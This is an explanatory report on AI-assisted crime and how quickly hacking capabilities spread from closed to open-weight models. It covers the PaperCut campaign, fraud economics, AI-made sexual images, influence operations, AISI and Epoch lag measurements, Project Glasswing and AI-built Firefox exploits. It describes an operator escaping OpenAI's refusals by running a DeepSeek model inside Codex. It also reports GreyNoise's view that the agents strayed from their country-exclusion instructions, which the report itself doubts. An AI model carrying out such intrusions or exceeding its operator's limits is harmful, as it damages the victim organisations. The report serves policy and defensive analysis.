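Two security companies published accounts on 9 September. GreyNoise, which watches attackers through a network of decoy machines, wrote *Agents Gone Wild*. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the attacker's working files, which the company found on a server that anyone could read. Both accounts describe a single operator, probably a Russian speaker according to GreyNoise. Nobody has publicly identified this person, and there may have been more than one.

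The operator started with an empty folder on 31 August, used AI to work out how to exploit the flaws, and practised on a private copy of the software. Just under four hours after starting, the operator broke into a real target for the first time. Two hours later, the operator had administrator rights over a victim's entire network. Hundreds of agents then worked through lists of targets, at one point breaking into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Schools, universities and other educational bodies had 204 of the servers, probably because they are PaperCut's main customers.

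The agents collected login details from 280 of the servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. They could gain access faster than one person could decide how to use it. Full control took seven minutes at an American high school, but elsewhere there were delays of several days, which GreyNoise attributes entirely to the operator's inaction.

The operator's goal is also unclear. Nevan Beal of Blackpoint told The Hacker News (*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026) that the methods were consistent with gaining network access, which some criminals sell to others, but that there was too little evidence to confirm this. The campaign gives a good measure of how many attacks were attempted and succeeded, but we can tell almost nothing about the damage until we know what happened to the victims afterwards.

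### Which models, and how much the human did

The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex supplied the harness, a program that lets a model run commands, read the results and edit files, but according to GreyNoise, the model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's refusals and account bans therefore could not stop the operator, because those safeguards only cover OpenAI's own models.

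Blackpoint Cyber found clear signs that a person was in charge. The AI's notes mention work "requested by user" and a long scan "interrupted by user". Nothing in the files shows a model discovering the flaws, choosing hundreds of targets and breaking into them without human involvement. Much of the speed came from ordinary programs, which could attack up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds.

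The AI seems to have contributed the work between runs. When an early run failed on 291 targets, the project's notes sorted the failures by cause so that the next attempt could address each one separately. Later notes record faults in the attack code, the repairs, and one repair that a later change undid. A new session could also use the notes to continue where the last one had stopped. A skilled criminal could do all this by hand, but it is slow and tedious, and Blackpoint considers the human effort saved more important than any new technique.

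Mass break-ins do not require AI. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. The PaperCut campaign was smaller, but it stands out for how little time and, apparently, how few people it took to get from a public announcement to hundreds of victims.

The campaign also tests the prediction by Murray and colleagues' simulated experts that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts per attacker. The reasoning about infrastructure looks weak here. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, a follow-up by the security company Hunt.io, traced the exposed tools to a single machine whose logs recorded 2,165 attempts. The experts were right about attention, since two companies had exposed the operation within ten days and national response teams later notified victims. But by then the operator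 had broken into hundreds of servers.

### The list of countries to avoid

The operator had a list of 28 countries the agents were supposed to avoid, including Russia, most other former Soviet states, China, Iran, Brazil and South Africa. Criminals who live in or near Russia often avoid local victims so that the local police won't pursue them, but the files contain no explanation for this list.

GreyNoise found victims in several of the excluded countries and interpreted this as the agents departing from their instructions, though it could not say why. It counted 20 compromised servers in eight of those countries, under 5 per cent of the total: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) also names Russia, but GreyNoise's table lists no victim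 there.

The agents may have attacked most of the 20 servers before being told to avoid the countries they were in. Blackpoint Cyber reports that the list of excluded countries changed during the campaign, and that a later instruction told the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, which account for 16 of the 20 servers, out of new target lists. GreyNoise, however, believes the list dated from earlier campaigns, in which case the later instruction looks more like an attempt to correct a mistake. An ordinary script filtered targets by looking up each server's location in a database, and such databases sometimes put a server in the wrong country.

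There is little evidence that the agents ignored an order. Still, there were victims in these places, which the operator had wanted to avoid, and the operator did not have time to check hundreds of targets by hand. A person who directs many agents can do harm they did not intend, so an attacker's wish to spare hospitals, for example, is a poor safeguard.

### Other attacks with one person and many steps

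Check Point Research describes a single operator who compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, using an arrangement of AI tools similar to the one in the PaperCut case.

In September 2026 a criminal using the 3AM ransomware and other known tools broke into a British school's network and went on to reach other schools. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu inferred from the timing of the commands that a person chose each task and a language model rewrote the commands that failed. When a command failed, another version followed within 40 to 101 seconds, no matter how much of it had changed, whereas moving on to a new task took minutes. A human would usually take longer to rewrite a whole command than to change one word. Baciu's interpretation is plausible, but the investigators never saw the attacker's machine and cannot say which model it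 was, or whether the person was copying text in and out of a chatbot.

Many criminals use AI less ambitiously. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut*, leaked conversations from a ransomware group called The Gentlemen show members using AI to write code, solve technical problems and produce documents. The AI did not direct their attacks.

### What a small model can do

Running hundreds of agents takes a fair amount of computing, but many frauds need much less. In *Small models, big threats* (RAND, January 2026), Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models. The model size needed to average 35 per cent on six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year, which probably ended around May 2025 because the paper's web sources date from then or earlier. That score is below the top model's 52 per cent, and developers can train a model to do well on tests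 without making it more useful. But the size needed fell at every score that Puri examined.

Puri then estimated the computing needed to run four harmful campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Each campaign was based on a real event.

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated scale |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Theft of more than $46 million from Ubiquiti Networks in 2015 | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
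| Fake nude images | The DeepNude app of 2019 | About 100,000 images |
| Voice-clone fraud | Calls in the voice of a relative or friend | A live conversation with replies in a second or two |
| Political bots | Automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |

A single chip, either an NVIDIA V100 (an old data-centre processor) or the M2 Ultra in Apple's desktop computers, could have covered a large part of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would have covered even the highest estimates.

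These simulations measured how much computing the attacks would need, not whether they would succeed. In the phishing case, for example, Puri assumed that the attacker had already got into the company's email accounts, which is often the hard part. Puri also accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, though they have kept improving. The study does establish that a shortage of computing won't stop such campaigns. Governments could not easily create a shortage, because honest users need more computing than attackers do. One ordinary experiment in predicting protein structures uses enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of fake images, posts or spoken words.

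### Why most feasible attacks never happen

Most internet users lose nothing in a typical year, even though so many people could run a fraud from home. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), written well before criminals had chatbots to help them. A criminal who attacks millions of strangers can't search for each person's weakest point. Security experts often imagine an attacker who does this to a single target. A mass attack has to make money on average across everyone the criminal tries, and most attacks that would work on somebody would not be profitable at that scale.

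Let c be the cost of trying one person, q the chance that the attempt works, and v the money the criminal keeps from a success. Ignoring the cost of setting up, a mass attack pays only if

q·v > c.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of guessing a password from the name of somebody's dog. This would open some accounts, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

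Some invented figures show how AI changes this sum. Suppose the trick works on one person in a thousand and brings in $200 each time, an average of 20 cents per person tried. If a human researcher costs $1 per person, a criminal who tries a million people spends $1 million to bring in $200,000. If an AI model does the research for one cent per person, the criminal spends $10,000 and makes a profit of $190,000. The attack becomes profitable even though people are no more gullible and their passwords no weaker than before.

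AI therefore reduces effort per victim more than any other limit on mass crime. That effort affects how criminals write as well as whom they attack. Herley argued in another paper, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are From Nigeria?* (2012), that a ridiculous first email can be profitable because it puts off sceptical people, who would otherwise reply, take up hours of the scammer's time and never pay. When a model writes the replies, a doubtful correspondent takes up almost none of that time, so the scammer can use a believable story. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less foreign than traditional ones.

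Competition still limits what each attacker can earn from cheap attacks, because an account can be emptied only once and a trick that is cheap for one gang is cheap for its rivals. If twenty gangs ran the hypothetical dog-name attack on the same million people, they would share the $200,000, and each would take $10,000, exactly what it had spent. Victims could still lose as much as before, or more if competition drove gangs to new tricks.

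Cashing out is the limit that AI has changed least. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Florêncio and Herley argue that bank fraud is limited by a shortage of mules rather than of stolen passwords. Mules are people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can call back. Thieves need them because banks can reverse suspicious transfers. A gang with a million passwords and ten mules can rob only as many accounts as the mules can handle. AI may help to recruit mules or forge the documents for opening an account, but somebody still has to get the money past a bank. Cryptocurrency, which lets a victim send money that no bank can recall, has probably loosened this limit more than AI.

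The PaperCut campaign fits this picture fairly well. Break-ins had become very easy, yet the operator had done nothing further with most of the victims when GreyNoise last looked. One possible reason is that turning access into money still took human work.

### How much fraud involves AI

The best official figures for the United States come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Complaints rose from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, when losses were nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The 2025 figures were the first to count AI separately. Just over 22,000 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These were about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

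The FBI says that the AI figures may be too low. A victim who received a well-written email has no way to tell whether a model wrote it. The figures may also include complaints that mention AI only because the fraudster was selling shares in an imaginary AI company. Some of the $893 million would have gone to the same criminals without AI, and the total doesn't show how much, so it doesn't measure uplift.

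In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a boss or a supplier and asks for a payment. The crime depends on convincing messages, so AI should help it as much as any other. Puri quotes a security company's claim that phishing incidents rose by 1,265 per cent in the year to September 2023, and an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for losses to business email compromise in 2023. Two years later the losses were $3 billion, according to IC3. Better defences may have hidden a real increase in attacks, but losses have not grown nearly as much as the claimed rise in phishing, so writing the emails was probably never what limited these criminals.

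Investment fraud grew much faster, from about $4.6 billion in the FBI's figures for 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025. Victims often chat for weeks with a supposed friend or lover before they send any money, so each victim takes an unusual amount of work, and AI could save a lot of it. iTnews reports that the FBI confirmed AI's involvement in $632 million of the $8.6 billion, or 7 per cent. The rise is weak evidence that AI helps most with labour-intensive fraud, because investment scams were already growing quickly before chatbots were common, and many rely on cryptocurrency.

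### Sexual images, where nobody needs to make a profit

Economic analysis of attacks assumes a criminal who wants money, so it doesn't fit most people who make fake nude images of classmates. They have no reason to stop when they make no profit. They already know the victim and need only a photograph and a few seconds. Puri notes that people downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week in 2019, and that copies appeared elsewhere after the original was gone. The harm comes from many people who each do a little, and they need neither AI agents nor a leading model.

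The clearest counts are of AI-made sexual images of children, because these are illegal in most countries and specialist bodies collect reports of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, found 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These figures include only what its analysts found, but better searching is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

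The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports, received 67,000 reports with a link to AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The rise doesn't show how much AI-made abuse material increased, because most of the reports came from Amazon, according to a Bloomberg article from January 2026. Amazon had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected to train AI, and AI had not made those images.

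There is no comparable register for images of adults. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the group defined "sexualised". Even if it is several times too high, it shows that a closed model with weak safeguards and a huge audience can do this kind of harm on a scale that few downloadable tools could match.

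AI's contribution is easier to judge for fake nude photographs than for fraud. People could already make them with editing software, but doing it well took skill and time, and very few people bothered. Most of the recent growth probably would not have happened without AI.

### Influence campaigns and the limits of reach

Propagandists don't need to make a profit either, but they do need people's attention. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

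The Russian campaign operated in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and centred on a bogus research institute called the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of what the centre published was the employees' own research, not AI text, though the operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

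OpenAI rated the campaign category 5 on a six-step scale of how far such operations spread. It was the first campaign at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. Some of the false claims drew official denials. The operators' own reports are less reliable evidence of their success, because people reporting to their bosses have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media in bulk, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed them. In both cases, the part that reached an audience relied on something besides volume: real researchers, forged documents, or editors willing to publish an unknown contributor.

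Small models can already persuade people who read their output. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on politics than a human comparison group. But people in an experiment have agreed to take part, while a propagandist with a downloaded model and ten thousand fake accounts would first have to get strangers on social media to stop and read. A company whose chatbot millions of people already use would find that much easier, but there are only a few such companies.

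## The time between a new capability and its spread

Diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. During the lag, the capability comes with the closed model's safeguards. Afterwards, anyone who can pay for the computing can use it without those safeguards. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, while most estimates from 2026 of the lag for AI that can hack are between four and seven months.

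### What shortens the lag

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. The computing to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

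A developer can also train a new model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 in this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak results in hacking tests fit the accusation. Fable's safeguards restrict hacking work, so there may have been few hacking answers to copy. If so, safeguards on a closed model can also slow the spread of the capabilities they restrict, though Moonshot's next model did much better a few months later.

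Published methods save newcomers a lot of trial and error. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

A leak can cut the lag to almost nothing. In 2023 Meta offered its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and a week later somebody put it online. If someone stole and published the weights of a leading closed model, its capabilities would spread immediately, without any rival having to catch up.

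### AISI's measurement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in this ability. AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well as two new open-weight ones and counted the months between their release dates.

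The first test had 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require a security specialist with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

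The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking when it came out. AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

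The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if the weaker model can sometimes succeed.

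AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the attacker started with a foothold inside it, so the results overstate what any of these models could do to a well-guarded company. This matters less for the lag, because the open and closed models were tested under the same easy conditions. AISI didn't make a special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The tests covered only hacking, so they don't show how long the lag is in biology.

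Every closed model in these comparisons came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, so the July results could not show whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that they did. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it did about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" while open-weight models have become more capable.

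### Why the estimates differ

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different method at Epoch AI. They placed models on an index that reduces cybersecurity results to a single score, and looked for when the best closed models had scored as high as the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3. AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on AISI's own tasks and reported short tasks and long attacks separately. A single index would have blended GLM-5.2's lags of four and seven months into one figure between them.

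Measuring a gap in months can also be misleading when progress is uneven. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January and a new one scores 70 in April. An open-weight model that scores 69 in September beats January's model but not April's, so a strict comparison puts it eight months behind. If it scored 70, the same comparison would put it five months behind.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, which may make open-weight models seem less far behind than they are. Such preparation does not explain why AISI, which used its own tasks, found a shorter lag than Epoch.

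Another difference is how many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, testers let a model use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, so a tester who sets a low token limit can miss much of a model's ability. Lyptus put open-weight models 5.7 months behind the leading models. The length of tasks that leading models could manage had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

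Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was level with the American model Opus 4.6 at hacking, but overall was level only with GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025.

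| Measurement | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |
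| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, index | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind at hacking than in general, and CAISI's suggest the opposite, so there is not yet a good basis for saying which skills spread first. Defenders should plan for the shorter estimates of the lag, because being ready two months early is a much smaller problem than being two months late.

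### How fast a given score gets cheaper

A capability keeps spreading after the first open-weight model has it, because the price of using it falls. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

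Some prices have fallen much faster. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate. The price of a long computer attack may fall more slowly than the price of answering test questions.

The hardware requirement falls too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of leading models within a year. This adds a second lag, because people who can rent large computers get a capability before people with a gaming PC, whom no hosting company can monitor.

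### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at any time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so governments can hope to keep track of the few companies that can afford it. A fixed capability, however, costs the most for the first developer, who has to use the chips and training methods of the day and pay for failed experiments. Later developers spend less because they have better chips and methods and know that it can be done.

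Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, to show how strange this would be for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. In reality, the amount needed for a bomb has not fallen like this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can still base its inspections on kilograms of material.

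Toner's alternative is to use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer. During the buffer, only a few actors have the capability, but everyone can see what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. Toner counts the buffer from when somebody can clearly forecast the capability, which may be well before any model has it. If the forecast comes F months before the first closed model and the diffusion lag is L months, defenders have F + L months. With a lag of five months, a defence that takes a year to put in place will be late if work starts when the model appears, but just in time if it starts seven months earlier. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer as much as slower release can. Toner favours both, though she opposes trying to stop a capability from ever spreading.

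For computer attacks, Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of power, water and similar systems, build the best models into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, her list includes checks on buyers of key services and materials, stocks of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort required.

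The plan depends on the buffer being long enough, and Toner says it may not be. Several dangers could arrive together, or the operators of essential services might be unable to change their habits in time. Somebody could also find a technique that makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all because people would already have the models on their computers.

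### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use this time by dividing harm from AI into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Safeguards and restricted release act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the last three, by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying its effects.

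Adaptation reduces expected harm, N·p·s·D, without changing the number of people with access (N). Avoidance lowers the number of attempts each person makes (p), defence lowers each attempt's chance of success (s), and remedy lowers the damage from each success (D). Halving p, s and D would cut expected harm to an eighth. The table gives examples from Bernardi and colleagues.

| | Phishing to steal a company's secrets | Terrorist cyberattack on essential services |
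|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Agreements between countries to bring attackers to justice |
| Defend | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, let few people see sensitive files | AI-assisted defence, networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation |

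The paper does not rank these measures by effectiveness. Threats of punishment do little against an attacker nobody can identify. Remedying harm is also very different when the initial harm is an infection, because each case can cause more while the authorities are still responding.

Speed is a harder problem for the framework. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to AI with the fall in pedestrian accidents and smoking in Britain, which took decades of deliberate effort, including speed limits and road safety campaigns. The capabilities in AISI's tests spread in about five months. Adaptation on that timescale has to rely mostly on measures already in place, such as backups, update systems and emergency plans.

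### Project Glasswing

Anthropic deliberately created a delay between a new capability and its spread when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) explains that instead of selling the model, the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access so that they could look for flaws in their own and other people's software. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated computer attacks from start to finish by itself.

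*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Glasswing defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has strong abilities of the same kind. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026), planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. The buffer before the capability spread therefore lasted a little under five months.

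That date depends on what counts as comparable. Lee and Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 seems able to do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well. By a stricter standard, the buffer may have lasted until November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would make it seven months rather than five, which is still a short time to repair the world's software.

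Finding the 10,000 vulnerabilities is only the first part of the job. Somebody then has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing, and get people to install it. If the defenders found all 10,000 between April and late September, they averaged more than 50 a day, and the number of developers who receive such reports did not grow as fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly use flaws that were publicly known but not yet repaired.

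In late October, so many critical flaws were found in widely used software that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain, and interprets this as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. That is a fair reading, but the strain could also mean that the system was falling behind. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers used before the owners of the affected machines had fixed them.

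Glasswing very probably did some good, because each flaw that defenders found and fixed before August was one fewer for GLM-5.3 to find. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since many of the flaws might have stayed hidden for years if no AI had looked for them. The benefits went first to organisations Anthropic had chosen. A comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a maintainer of the OCaml programming language who publicly asked Glasswing for access and was meanwhile using DeepSeek V4-Pro and his own Claude account.

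### How a fix can help attackers first

Fixing more flaws also gives attackers more fixes to study. Many programs, including the Firefox web browser, are open source, which means anyone can see their code. Developers usually add a fix to the public code before sending it to users in the next update, and the time in between is called the patch gap. During that time, an expert can use the fix to find the flaw while ordinary users are still running the faulty version. Turning a fix into an attack used to take so much time and skill that few people could do it.

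Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could use such fixes to build attacks on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. For each of six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, they gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when the version came out. It succeeded all six times, in as little as 12 hours. Each exploit was a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

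Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the Firefox research as a whole cost more than $100,000, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Someone like that would struggle to pay for the preparation, though a criminal gang might not. Here too, the first group to develop the attack pays the most. If it shared or sold the results of its preparation, others might need little more than the $1,000.

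The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 on it. They warn against taking much comfort from this, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due within days. Still, the failure suggests that a well-defended program can be considerably more expensive to attack. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

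After a fix becomes public, users are exposed for the time it takes to reach them, minus the time an attacker needs to exploit the flaw it reveals. Suppose a fix becomes public a week before it reaches users. An attacker who needs two weeks is too late, but one who needs two days has five days to attack. Cutting the wait to three days would leave only one day of exposure. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and shorten the wait between test versions and the final release.

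Flaws may be hard to keep secret. When open-source developers learn of a serious flaw, they often tell a small group under an embargo and publish nothing until the fix is ready. Schneier quotes a developer whose own AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, before any public fix existed, so a rumour can be enough. Keeping a program's source code secret gives only limited protection, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos could work from fixes to Windows, for which outsiders have only the finished program. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on this task, but expect them to improve at it.

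### Who is left unpatched

Even a timely fix protects only the users who install it. The PaperCut attacker began four days after the company released its emergency fix and still broke into hundreds of servers. Browsers mostly update themselves, but if updates failed for 5 per cent of a browser's 200 million users, 10 million people would remain exposed.

Other equipment is much harder to protect. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist who expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to industrial systems and connected devices, such as old security cameras, door controls, and heating and ventilation controllers. Owners often don't know they have these devices and seldom update them. Some manufacturers have gone out of business or stopped writing fixes, so owners can only replace the devices or take them off the network.

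Even organisations that keep track of their machines may have good reasons to delay updates. A hospital has to be sure that an update won't stop a scanner from working, and a factory may have to halt production to install one. A critic of open release, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. A buffer of five months helps such organisations only if they use it for measures that don't depend on quick updates, such as separating old machines from the internet and practising how to work without them.

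### Why biology takes longer

A developer can sometimes fix a software flaw in a day and copy the fix to a million computers at almost no cost. A vaccine takes longer because companies must test and manufacture it, and health workers must give it to one person at a time. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but it still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country. A year after that, only about half of the world's population had completed a first course.

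Cleaner indoor air works even against airborne diseases nobody has identified yet, so people can prepare it in advance. But somebody has to improve ventilation or install filters building by building, and owners often keep such systems for 15 or 20 years. A government that began this work when a dangerous capability first appeared in a closed model would have improved very few buildings by the time an open-weight model had the same capability.

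Biological attackers are slower too. The PaperCut operator went from an empty folder to a first victim in less than four hours, while most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could not complete the central laboratory tasks in eight weeks. So once AI advice on biology has spread, more people should be able to act on it only after a further delay of unknown length.

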